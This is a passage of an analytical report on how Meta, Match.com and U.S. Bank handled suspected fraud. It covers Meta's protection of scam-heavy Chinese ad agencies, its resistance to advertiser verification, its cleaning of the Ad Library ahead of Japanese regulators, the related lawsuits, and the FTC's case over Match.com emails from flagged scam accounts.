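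The agencies can share their protected accounts with smaller agencies, which let advertisers use them. Yinolink, one of Meta's official partners, advertised an "80% lower chance of suspension than other regular agents". An exemption that customers can buy will tend to attract those who expect to be flagged, because scammers may need it to stay in business, while honest shops gain little from it. Even if most of the agencies' customers were honest when Meta introduced the protection, that may no longer be true.

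Meta hired a consultancy, Propellerfish, to find out why its Chinese business produced so many banned ads. The consultants concluded that "Meta's own behaviour and policies" were fostering corruption in the market. They found that TikTok was stricter and that Google required thorough identity checks, although both also sold ads through networks of Chinese agencies.

### The China enforcement team

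In 2024, Meta set up a team to deal with fraud from China. In the second half of that year, banned ads fell from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese ad revenue. At 2024 revenue levels, that difference is worth about $1.8 billion a year, not counting anything Meta would earn by reselling the ad space.

According to a document from late 2024, the team was then "asked to pause" its work because of an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Reuters reported that Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on approving new Chinese agencies to "unlock" revenue. The newly approved agencies brought in advertising at a rate of $240 million a year, half of which broke Meta's rules. Meta reinstated the freeze in late 2024. By mid-2025, banned ads had risen to about 16% of its revenue from China.

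Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its disbanding. According to Stone, Zuckerberg told teams to "redouble efforts" against scams and other serious harms everywhere, including in China. Stone's account could be true even though the team paused after the "follow-up from Zuck", because other executives may have decided how to carry out the new strategy. Reuters could not establish Zuckerberg's role.

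The rise to 16% doesn't show exactly how much the team achieved, because Meta also admitted new agencies and shelved other measures against scams. But a plan to make the team temporary does not explain why Meta lowered its target. In February 2025, managers decided not to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of ads from other countries, although that goal had seemed close a few months earlier. They aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm" coming from China. Stone said Meta did this to concentrate on the most serious harms worldwide.

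The revenue guardrail of about $135 million per half-year would have made another such crackdown difficult. The ads involved in the cut from 19% to 9% were worth about $900 million per half-year, so the loss could easily have exceeded the guardrail, even allowing for resale of the ad space.

### The 800 accounts

In May 2025, Meta's staff noticed a spike in violations and examined a sample of Chinese ads. They identified 800 accounts that had run $28 million worth of violating ads in the previous month. The ads included scams, illegal casinos, sexual content and weapons. More than 75% of the spending came from accounts protected by Meta's partnership with the agencies.

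One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled these accounts. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only a small group of accounts that, according to human reviewers, ran banned ads almost exclusively. Those accounts accounted for $2.8 million of the violating ads each month, a tenth of the total. The team wanted to check first that colleagues responsible for ad growth wouldn't object.

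Meta may be this cautious because the agencies also bring in a great deal of legitimate advertising, and punishing them could put all of it at risk. The banned ads alone don't seem valuable enough to explain the caution. At $28 million a month, they would bring in $336 million a year, less than 2% of Meta's Chinese revenue. When a company reaches thousands of customers through a few intermediaries, each intermediary can become too valuable to punish.

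Early in 2025, Meta had begun a milder measure, paying agencies less if they brought in too many scams, but this does not appear to have changed many agencies' behaviour. The staff didn't expect much from closing accounts either. They concluded in their document that "it's likely the revenue will return," since the advertisers could move to accounts that were still open.

Stone told Reuters that the figures in the document were not final and that Meta had removed "many dozens" of accounts. He also said that over 18 months, Meta had blocked or removed 46 million ads submitted through its Chinese partners, usually before anyone saw them. Lazarus said Meta detected and disabled more than 99% of the agency accounts found to be breaking its fraud policies without waiting for a report. That percentage excludes any accounts that nobody caught.

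### A reporter's test ads

In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters tested the protection by advertising a fake investment with a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He approached three smaller agencies that had access to protected accounts and told them the ads would break Meta's rules. All three agreed, for a sign-up fee of $30 or less and a slightly higher commission.

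The ads began running within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. More than three dozen people got in touch, and Horwitz told them the offer was a test. Meta's advertising software had suggested additional versions of the ads, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

In an earlier test without an agency, Meta's systems had shut down a flagged ad immediately. The contrast suggests that the agency accounts made a difference, but a few ads can't show how large it was. Reuters did not report whether Meta's systems had flagged the agency ads and left them running, or had failed to detect them. After Reuters presented its findings, Meta deleted its public directory of agency partners and put the programme under review.

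### Mistake prevention or protection of income

There are good reasons to give large accounts an extra review. Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day when the Board studied cross-check, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day. A mistake on an account with millions of followers affects far more people than one on an ordinary account, whether Meta removes a harmless post or leaves up a harmful one.

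Whether a flagged post should stay up during review depends on how often the first flag is wrong. Meta told the Board that reviewers had overturned between 30% and 90% of the flags on listed accounts, depending on the period. At 90%, leaving the posts up is better unless showing a harmful post for a day is more than nine times as bad as hiding a harmless one for a day. At 30%, leaving them up is better only if hiding the harmless post is more than 2.3 times as bad as showing the harmful one. A company trying only to limit the damage from mistakes would therefore hide more posts during review when the overturn rate fell.

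The case for leaving suspect material up during review is weaker for ads than for news posts. A journalist's post about a battle may be worthless if it is held for two days, but most shops can wait two days for an ad to run. Meta also earns money from a flagged ad while it stays up. Reuters did not report how often reviewers cleared the flagged ads from Chinese agencies. If they cleared nearly all of them, "mistake prevention" would be an accurate name for the system.

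A high overturn rate doesn't prove that the flags were wrong, because reviewers who are afraid of offending a celebrity or a big advertiser will also overturn many flags. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether these decisions were correct. Meta could check by having independent reviewers judge a sample of the same posts and ads without knowing how much the account spends or who manages the relationship. If they upheld many more of the flags, the original reviewers were probably protecting the accounts.

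Under the newer system, which was open to everyone, reviewers overturned 70% to 80% of flags. But they had to review the listed accounts first, and if nobody reached an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta removed it. If Meta had wanted to correct as many mistakes as possible, it would have sent reviewers wherever flags were most often wrong, which in some periods was not the listed accounts. Meta could reply that a mistake on a large account does more damage, but it would need to show that the lists reflected this damage and not just spending.

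The clearest evidence comes from cases where a person had already confirmed the violation, because leniency in those cases can't be explained as correcting a mistaken flag. The normal penalty for posting intimate images like those in the Neymar case was to disable the account, but Meta told the Board that it had only removed the content. It later announced a deal for Neymar to stream games exclusively on Facebook. The decision not to punish the Chinese agencies also came after staff had examined the ads, and staff recorded revenue as the reason.

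The Board recommended that Meta take accounts off the list if they repeatedly break the rules. Meta agreed to review such accounts sooner, but said that violations alone were not enough reason to take them off. It argued that a mistake could still be especially severe for the community "or Meta's business interests".

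## Fines, verification laws and lawsuits over Meta's scam ads

How strictly Meta treats suspected scammers depends partly on how much it expects governments and courts to make it pay. Documents described in the Reuters series that The Pulitzer Prizes reprinted show that Meta's staff considered fines for scam ads certain and expected them to reach up to $1 billion. But scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a famous brand or person, were bringing in $3.5 billion every six months. Staff wrote in November 2024 that this almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads".

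At that rate, Meta would earn back the $1 billion in under eight weeks. The sum also equals about a day and a half of Meta's total ad revenue. That revenue reached $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which six consumer and advocacy groups filed in a lawsuit against Meta.

Fines give Meta a financial reason to set a stricter threshold only to the extent that banning more scammers would reduce them. If Meta will pay $1 billion whatever it does, a stricter threshold lowers its revenue without lowering the fines. If halving the revenue from these ads would also halve the fines, Meta would save $500 million once but lose up to $3.5 billion a year, minus whatever it earned by reselling the ad space.

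According to the same November document, Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone said this was not company policy. But the plan executives gave Zuckerberg in October 2024 focused on countries where Meta feared regulators would soon act.

The $1 billion estimate may have been too low. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion after a jury found that the company had misled consumers about the privacy of their data. Two months earlier, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by nearly all US states that it designed its platforms to addict children. Both cases show how expensive claims by US states can become, though neither was about scam ads.

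### The cost of verifying every advertiser

Many regulators want Meta to adopt universal advertiser verification, an identity check that every advertiser must pass before its ads can run. In late 2025, most advertisers needed only a name, a birthdate and either an email address or a phone number, so a scammer banned under one name could sign up under another. Verification makes bans harder to evade, whatever threshold Meta sets for banning advertisers.

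Meta's staff estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion to introduce, and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to 4.8% of total revenue. At 2024 revenue, 4.8% is about $7.9 billion a year, far more than the cost of introducing the checks. Some of the lost revenue would come from honest businesses that never completed the check, and some from scammers whose business Meta says it does not want. Managers also worried that fewer businesses would buy "Verified for Business", a badge and support package costing up to $349.99 a month, if everyone had to pass a check anyway.

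Technical difficulty was not the main obstacle to verifying all advertisers. Meta had required identity documents from US political advertisers since 2018, and its staff thought they could introduce universal verification in any country in less than six weeks. Google announced a similar policy in 2020 and had verified more than 90% of its advertisers by 2025.

In November 2024, Meta's staff suggested promising to verify all advertisers, partly so that the company could set its own timetable and definition of verification. They planned to announce this in the first half of 2025, but Meta's leadership postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. The company instead took a stance it called "reactive only" in its documents, accepting universal verification only where the law required it. Meta still expanded its checks, and the share of its ad revenue from advertisers it considered verified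 rose from 55% in 2024 to 70% by late 2025. It then set a target of 90% for the end of 2026.

Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it worked best alongside more effective tools. This view has some support, because Propellerfish, the consultancy that studied Meta's Chinese business, found that scammers were using AI to forge documents in case Meta asked for them.

### Taiwan's fine for each unverified ad

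In 2023, after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, Taiwan ordered social media platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta got the extra time it asked for, but did not fix the problem to the government's satisfaction. In 2024, regulators demanded that large platforms verify all advertisers. According to Meta's staff, the fine would be $180,000 for every unverified scam ad.

Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

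Before the rule, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke the company's policies against false advertising or banned products. That implies total advertising sales there of about $1.9 billion a year. About 10,600 fines a year, or 29 a day, would have equaled those sales.

The rule was also easier to enforce than a general duty to fight scams. Regulators only had to find a scam ad and check whether Meta had verified the advertiser. They didn't have to find out Meta's threshold or argue about how certain it had been that the advertiser was a fraud. But they collected very little. Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 in 2025 for four violations.

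Estimates of how much the rule reduced scam ads vary widely. Meta's own tests found that verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in Taiwan and in Singapore, which had a similar rule. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that investment scam ads fell by 96% and impersonation scam ads by 94%.

The two sets of figures measure different things. Meta estimated the immediate effect of verification on scam ads in general. The ministry reported on two types of scam over about a year, during which Taiwan also built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform and a portal where citizens could report fraud. If those two types had made up 30% of all scam ads, a 95% fall in them would have cut the total by about 29% with no decline in other scams. Reuters did not report how the ministry counted scams, so the ministry's figures are weak evidence of what verification alone achieved.

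### Where the blocked ads went

Many scammers advertise in several countries at once. When Meta stopped showing an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, its systems showed them more often elsewhere. According to a March 2025 document, the revenue "was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and the harm would move too.

This makes Taiwan's experience harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that Taiwan and a neighbour each see 100 scam ads, and a new rule moves 29 of Taiwan's to the neighbour. A researcher who compared Taiwan's 71 ads with the neighbour's 129 would credit the rule with removing 58, although the total has not changed. Some of the ads blocked in Taiwan probably did disappear, but Reuters did not report how many.

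Rerouting also reduced the cost of complying, because Meta recovered much of the lost revenue in other markets. Its staff concluded that unless Meta enforced verification globally, it would be moving scams more than fighting them. In briefing notes prepared for Zuckerberg, they also warned that regulators in the countries receiving the extra scams were likely to respond with their own rules. Reuters could not determine whether Zuckerberg saw the notes.

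### Japan and the Ad Library

In 2024, Japanese regulators were angry about ads for fraudulent investments and ads with fake celebrity endorsements, and Meta feared that they would require it to verify all advertisers. In response, Meta removed many scam ads and tried to make the rest harder for regulators to find.

Regulators were checking Meta's progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan were using to find scam ads in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. The aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Eventually the staff found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of that week.

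A prominent lawmaker, Fumiaki Kobayashi, told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not introduce the verification rule. It is unclear whether the clean-up persuaded the government, but Meta's staff considered the method successful enough to use in other countries.

It became part of what they called a "general global playbook". About a year before an expected law, Meta would offer voluntary verification and ask regulators for time to see whether it worked. Six months later, it would require checks for "new and risky" advertisers. If the government still made verification mandatory for everyone, Meta would ask for an extension.

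Stone replied that Meta had deleted the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. He also denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation. Each deletion did protect people, but the searches no longer gave regulators a fair picture of the remaining ads. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in a country and the regulators' usual searches would find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 reduces scam ads by 5%, while the number regulators find falls to zero.

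A regulator can avoid this problem by using measures that the company can't predict or edit. It could draw its own random sample of the ads that people see, or count victims through banks and the police. Singapore's police reported in February 2024 that more than 90% of the city's social media fraud victims had met the scammer through Facebook or Instagram. That share will fall only if fewer people lose money through Meta's platforms or more lose it through others.

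### Section 230 and its limits

In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, protects Meta from most claims by scam victims. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else supplied. Judge Ryan Nelson (2024) explained the law's origin in *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, an opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In 1995, a New York court had treated the internet company Prodigy as the publisher of a user's libellous message because Prodigy removed some other offensive messages. That ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all, and Congress passed Section 230 to remove that reason.

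The law therefore protects platforms that look for scams and miss some, but it also protects those that make little effort to find them. Because this protection leaves platforms bearing only a small share of the harm, the threshold that is best for them stays high.

One way around Section 230 is to show that the company broke its own promise. Christopher Calise lost about $49 on a car-engine kit that never arrived, according to MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads*. He and another user sued Meta and sought to represent a class of victims. The Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 blocked their claims for negligence, unfair competition and unjust enrichment, but not for breach of contract. Meta's terms said that it would "take appropriate action" against harmful conduct, and its duty to keep that promise does not depend on its being a publisher.

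In September 2025, the trial judge allowed the contract claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether Meta had broken its promise. Meta then got permission to seek an early appeal, which is before the Ninth Circuit. In September 2026, Meta argued that its terms "do not promise that Meta will accomplish the impossible task" of shielding every user from misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). Meta reads the passage as a warning to users that it may remove what they post. Tech Justice Law and its allies respond that Meta wrote "we will", and that a disclaimer about other people's content doesn't cancel Meta's own promise.

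Eric Goldman, in *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions*, objects that a court that decides what counts as "appropriate" is second-guessing the editorial decisions that Section 230 protects. A win for the users might also achieve little in the long run, because Meta could rewrite its terms to promise less.

### When Meta's AI helps write the ad

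Section 230 covers only content that someone else supplied, so a platform can lose its protection by contributing materially to what makes an ad illegal. Several investors have tried this argument after losing money in "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which fraudsters promote a cheap stock and then sell their own shares.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's Advantage+ software used AI to generate some of the text and images in the scam ads. The same software had offered extra slogans for the Reuters reporter's test ads. According to Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled in March 2026 that Section 230 would not protect Meta if the investors' allegation was true. A court had earlier accepted a similar argument in a suit by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest over fake cryptocurrency ads.

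Seeborg still dismissed the investors' suit, Bouck, in June under a federal law that bars most state-law class actions over false statements about securities. The law applied because, if Meta had helped write the ads, the suit was about Meta's own false statements. In July, another judge dismissed two similar suits for the same reason. They involved nearly $30 million in losses, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. Victims of fake shops or health products would not face this obstacle, since they did not buy securities.

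On the day of the first Bouck ruling, Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*. Scammers had used the likenesses of two financial advisers, who argued that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. Seeborg held that spreading someone else's fraud with neutral tools is protected. *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the advisers tried again but conceded that the impersonation had taken place only in WhatsApp group chats. Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reported that the judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling" at a hearing in August.

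In the March Bouck ruling, Seeborg wrote that even a cursory look at the ad would have raised suspicion. Meta answered that software had reviewed the ad, and Seeborg found this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman complains that the judge never properly considered when a machine can be said to "know" something. If courts treated a high fraud score as knowledge, a company that scored an advertiser at 80% and kept running its ads could be worse off than one that never checked, which is the problem Congress tried to solve after the Prodigy case.

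### Suits by governments and a consumer group

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, alleging that it knowingly exposed users to fraud to increase its revenue. The complaint repeatedly cites the Reuters investigation, according to Reuters' *Meta is sued by US Virgin Islands over ads for scams* (2025). *Meta Seeks to Halt USVI Discovery Even After $18B Settlement* (Simon, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the two sides were still fighting over discovery, the stage at which each must hand over evidence.

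The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in Washington, D.C., in April 2026, and Santa Clara County sued it in California in May. Meta invoked Section 230 against the federation, which replied in July that the law does not grant "sweeping immunity", according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

Rhode Island became the first US state to bring such a case on 22 October 2026. Rhode Island Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* mainly alleges that Meta misled the public about its efforts against scams and that it helped create, refine and target the ads. Both allegations seem designed to avoid Section 230, the first by focusing on Meta's own statements and the second by treating Meta as a contributor to the ads. The state wants a penalty for each violation, repayment to consumers and the surrender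 of Meta's gains. It also asks the court to consider appointing a receiver, auditor or monitor, according to EconoTimes' *Rhode Island Says Meta Ads Posing ‘Higher Legal Risk’ Generated $7 Billion* (2026). A monitor could check figures for which outsiders now have to rely on Meta.

Stone called the Rhode Island suit "unfounded" and said that the attorney general had refused to discuss Meta's work against scams. The state's allegations were unproven when filed and rely heavily on documents that Reuters had already described, so they add little independent evidence about Meta's conduct. Discovery could produce more evidence.

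### Making platforms or banks pay the loss

A government can make a company repay scam victims instead of fining it. One of Meta's internal analyses estimated that such rules in Europe and Britain could cost up to $9.3 billion. If that is an annual figure, it is close to the $9.9 billion that universal verification would cost worldwide in its first year, based on 2024 revenue.

| Rule | Who bears the loss | When |
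|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: reimbursement rules, in force since October 2024 | The bank that sent the money and the bank that received it, half each | When a scammer tricks someone into a bank transfer, up to £85,000, unless the victim was grossly negligent |
| European Union: payment services regulation, as negotiators agreed it in November 2025 | The victim's bank, which can reclaim the money from an online platform | The bank pays if the scammer posed as the bank, among other cases. The platform pays if it knew of the fraudulent content and did not remove it |
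| Singapore: Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024 | The bank first, then the telecoms company | In certain phishing scams, if the company neglected a listed duty |
| Australia: Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 | Banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms, once the government has designated their sector | If the company failed in its duties, such as taking reasonable steps to prevent scams |

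The British rule gives Meta no new reason to stop suspicious ads, though it gives banks a strong one to stop suspicious payments. Yet a British regulator found that Meta's products played a part in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, more than twice the share of all other social platforms combined. Singapore's framework also leaves out social media platforms, which the government regulates separately.

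The European rule would make platforms liable for scam losses, but only after someone had alerted them. In the earlier example of a fraudster who does 20,000 of harm, a platform that had to repay all of it after a warning would ban the advertiser at a 5% probability of fraud. Before any warning, it would owe nothing and could keep its old threshold. The rule should therefore make platforms respond to reports faster, which would matter at Meta, where staff once dismissed most valid reports of scam messages. It would give platforms much less reason to search for unreported scams.

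Australia's approach could affect the threshold, because an ombudsman or court may have to decide whether banning only near-certain scammers is a "reasonable step". That is hard for an outsider to judge without the company's data. If platforms had to pay for every scam, nobody would need to make that judgement, but platforms might turn away small new advertisers whose business is worth too little to justify the risk.

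## Match.com's use of messages from accounts it had flagged as fraud

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Match Group, the owner of the dating site Match.com, in September 2019. Scammers on Facebook pay Meta to reach their victims, but the FTC said that on Match.com the people scammers contacted were often the ones who paid the company.

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019) alleges that from 2013 to mid-2018, Match withheld emails from suspected scammers when the recipient was a paying subscriber, but delivered them when the recipient had to buy a subscription to read them. Match disputed the allegations and a judge dismissed them before trial, so this description is the FTC's account of Match's internal data.

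### How Match treated flagged emails

Anyone could create a profile for free, but free users generally couldn't read the personal messages they received or see who had sent them. When a message arrived, Match automatically sent the free user an advertisement for a subscription. One included the lines "You caught his eye and now he's expressed interest in you" and "Could he be the one?"

Match also screened senders for signs of fraud. In the FTC's example, if a flagged user emailed three subscribers and three free users, Match withheld the emails to the subscribers until it had finished reviewing the sender but let the other three through. The outcome for each free user then depended on when they paid.

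| Recipient of an email from a flagged scammer | What the recipient saw |
|---|---|
| Already a subscriber | Nothing, because Match withheld the email and then deleted the account |
| Free user who subscribed before the review ended | The scammer's email |
| Free user who subscribed after the review ended | A notice that the sender's profile was "unavailable" |

When new subscribers complained about unavailable profiles, Match told some of them that the sender "may have temporarily hidden their profile".

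Between June 2016 and the beginning of May 2018, Match confirmed fraud in about 87.8% of the flagged accounts whose messages it had withheld. Over the same period, 2.25 million free users received about 4 million emails that Match would have withheld from subscribers. If 87.8% of these emails were also fraudulent, scammers sent about 3.5 million of them, or 5,000 a day. The real number could be higher, because the percentage is of accounts, not emails, and scammers probably send more emails than honest users.

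### The same flag with two different rules

Match treated messages to subscribers and free users differently because of a business rule it applied after its classifier had scored the sender. The same sender could email a subscriber and a free user on the same day, and the classifier, score and probability of fraud would be the same for both. Match therefore can't use the defence Meta can offer for its leniency towards large accounts, which is that its systems flag those accounts by mistake more often.

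A company could reasonably adopt such a rule to protect subscribers first, since they might reply to a scammer within minutes, while free users can't read the email and so can't be cheated yet. But free users who then subscribed could read a flagged email while Match was still reviewing the sender, which put them in the same danger as the subscribers Match was protecting.

Match could have avoided this by holding the email and the advertisement for it until the review was over. The wait would usually have been short. Match (2019) said in a public response to the lawsuit that it neutralised 85% of "potentially improper accounts" within four hours and 96% within a day.

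The complaint doesn't establish why Match adopted the rule. It does allege that Match tracked how many people subscribed after receiving these advertisements, so Match would have known that fraudulent messages were followed by sales.

### What the subscription figures prove

Match's analysis found that between June 2016 and May 2018, people bought 499,691 subscriptions within 24 hours of receiving an advertisement for a fraudulent message. Fraud did not cause all of these purchases, because some of the buyers would have subscribed anyway. New users are probably more likely both to subscribe and to hear from scammers. Some buyers may also have received a genuine message on the same day.

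The figure also seems to cover more than the double standard, because free users received advertisements for "likes" and "favorites" as well as emails, while the FTC describes the different treatment of subscribers only for emails. A smaller number in the complaint is more useful because it covers only emails that Match would have withheld from subscribers. Of the 2.25 million free users who received these emails, more than 250,000 (about 11%) subscribed within 24 hours.

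The complaint doesn't compare users who received emails about messages from flagged accounts with similar users who didn't, so it doesn't show how many subscribed because of the emails. Match could have measured this by withholding the emails from a random half of its free users. If, for example, 11% of recipients subscribed within a day and 8% of the others subscribed over a comparable day, the emails would have caused only about a quarter of the recipients' subscriptions. The end of the practice in mid-2018 doesn't provide a clean test either, because Match removed "favorites" and "winks" at about the same time.

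Still, coincidence is unlikely to explain all 250,000 subscriptions. A subscription counted only if it came within 24 hours of one of the 4 million emails, so the emails cover at most 4 million days. To produce 250,000 subscriptions in that time by chance, at least 6% of free users would have to subscribe each day, and half would subscribe within 11 days. That might be true of brand-new members, but it seems high for free users in general. The 24-hour limit also excludes anyone who subscribed because of an email but took two days to decide.

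### How a missed scammer could earn money

Match could gain a customer by letting a scammer's email through to a free user, whereas a bank that misses a card fraud often has to cover the loss. If all 250,000 people subscribed because of the flagged emails, and each bought three months at $23.99 a month (a price shown in the complaint), they would have paid Match about $18 million, or $4.50 for each of the 4 million emails. This probably overestimates the initial revenue from the emails, although it leaves out renewals.

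Free users couldn't tell a fraudulent email from a genuine one before paying, so both kinds sold subscriptions equally well. The profit from a fraudulent email, *r*, was therefore the same as the profit from a genuine one, *R*, and the formula for the company's threshold simplifies to *R*/*sH*. If *R* is $4.50, a company that considers only its own profit should deliver even emails it knows to be fraudulent, unless each one costs it more than $4.50 in refunds, lost customers and legal risk.

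Delivering a fraudulent email to someone who already subscribes earns Match.com roughly nothing, because there is no new subscription to sell, and it may drive the subscriber away. The company therefore has reason to protect its subscribers and not its free users, even when the fraud score is the same.

The harm to recipients could easily have been larger than Match's gain. According to the FTC, people filed more than 21,000 reports of romance scams in 2018, not just on Match.com, with total losses of $143 million, or about $6,800 per report. At that average, one victim for every 1,500 emails would be enough to bring the harm to $4.50 per email.

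Armour and colleagues found that misconduct damaged a company's market value when the victims were customers or investors. Match's alleged victims were its customers, yet the practice lasted about five years. Perhaps customers didn't punish Match because someone who found an "unavailable" profile couldn't tell that Match had suspected the sender before advertising the message.

### Match's defence

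Match said that fraud was "never good for business" and that the FTC had exaggerated the problem. It said the vast majority of users the FTC called fraudulent were spammers, bots and people promoting something, not romance scammers. If so, the average email did less harm than the word "fraudulent" suggests. But a person who subscribed to read a message from an admirer and found spam still paid because of a misleading advertisement.

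The FTC also alleged that in some months between 2013 and 2016, more than half of the "favorites" and new instant-message conversations that users received came from accounts that Match had identified as fraudulent. Match replied that it knew of no data supporting this claim and had since removed both features. It said the fraud rate for emails, by then the main way users communicated on the site, had been 1% or less since 2013.

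That rate and the FTC's figures could both be correct, because 3.5 million fraudulent emails would be 1% of 350 million. But a low overall rate doesn't explain why Match treated the flagged emails differently depending on who had paid, and Match's statement doesn't address this.

Match Group's *Match Responds to FTC lawsuit* (2019) accuses the FTC of misrepresenting internal emails and relying on "cherry-picked data". It also notes that the Justice Department had declined to take the case. The FTC first asked Match for documents in March 2017, so by the FTC's account, the practice continued for more than a year after Match learned of the investigation.

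### The ruling on the fraud claims

In March 2022, Judge Ed Kinkeade dismissed the FTC's two claims about the fraudulent messages: that Match's advertisements misled people, and that Match had exposed new subscribers to fraud. He based the dismissal on Section 230, which shields online services from most liability for content that others supply. He did not decide whether Match had done what the FTC described.

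The FTC argued that it was challenging only Match's own conduct, namely "knowingly using third-party content to generate its own deceptive ads". Kinkeade disagreed. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Key FTC Claims Against Match.com* quotes him as writing that without a message from a fraudulent or flagged account, "there can be no harm to any consumer". Advertising Law Updates' *Court Says Section 230 Immunity Bars Certain FTC False Advertising Claims* reports that he treated the automatic advertisements as neutral tools for passing on what users had written.

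One objection to this reasoning is that Match, not the scammer, wrote the words "he's expressed interest in you". Kinkeade answered that any message triggered an advertisement, whoever had sent it. The FTC had not alleged that Match created fake accounts or advertised only the flagged messages. But the advertisements were neutral only because Match sent them for every message it delivered. Its rule for delivering flagged emails was not neutral, since it depended on whether the recipient had paid.

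Kinkeade considered that rule under a second part of Section 230, which protects companies that try in good faith to block objectionable material. He saw the FTC's complaint as a challenge to how Match reviewed accounts, and dismissed the allegation of bad faith as "merely semantics". Congress passed Section 230 after the Prodigy ruling to encourage screening, but in this case the law also protected a company that allegedly withheld its screening from potential customers.

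*Quick Links from the Past Year, Part 7 (Section 230)*, on Eric Goldman's blog, called the decision a "rare and surprisingly bad loss" for the FTC. A later update to the post mentions a 2024 case in which an Ohio appeals court denied Match Group Section 230 protection for its own marketing claims. Other courts may therefore differ on what counts as a user's message and what counts as a company's advertisement.

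The dismissal was "with prejudice", so the FTC could not bring the two claims again in that court. After the FTC added a Match subsidiary to the case, Kinkeade dismissed the same claims against the subsidiary in August 2022, according to Mealey's *Judge Again Dismisses 2 FTC Claims Against Match* (2022).

The court record on PacerMonitor shows that Kinkeade also struck the FTC's request for "equitable monetary relief" on the first four claims, including the two about fraud. Even if the fraud claims had survived, the FTC could not have used them to recover customers' money in this way. It had sought $844 million, according to Global Dating Insights' *Match Group Avoid $844 Million Fine For Defrauding Customers*.

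### What the $14 million settlement covers

Match Group settled the rest of the case in August 2025 for $14 million, without admitting or denying the allegations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) covers three other practices. It requires Match to make subscriptions simple to cancel, stop locking out customers who dispute a charge, and state the conditions of its "six-month guarantee", under which customers who had not met "someone special" could get another six months free.

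The order contains no rule about messages from flagged accounts or the advertisements for them. Courthouse News' *Match Group to pay FTC $14 million* (2025) reported that the payment would end claims about scam advertisements, but this is true only in that the order resolves the whole lawsuit, which presumably ended any prospect of an appeal against the 2022 ruling. The FTC did not mention the fraudulent messages when it announced the settlement.

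The payment was less than a quarter of the $60 million that the FTC had offered to accept in November 2018, before it sued. Shrake (2025) reported in *Online Dating Company to Pay $14M to FTC* that a Match Group spokesperson put the payment at 5% of the agency's monetary demand, which implies a demand of about $280 million. The spokesperson also said that the alleged practices had either "ended years ago" or been mischaracterised by the FTC.

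The FTC can check whether Match is complying with the order, but Match only has to keep copies of marketing that concerns a guarantee. The FTC itself says Match stopped sending free users emails from flagged accounts in mid-2018, but the order would not prevent Match from starting again.

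## U.S. Bank's cap on money-laundering alerts

U.S. Bancorp, the parent of U.S. Bank, admitted that it had limited its search for money launderers to suit the size of its staff, whereas Match never admitted what the FTC alleged about its flagged messages. In February 2018 U.S. Bancorp accepted a detailed statement of facts, and in return prosecutors deferred two criminal charges for two years, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, a statement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. U.S. Bank mostly saved on investigators' wages, while Meta and Match stood to gain revenue by tolerating suspects.

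### How an alert becomes a report

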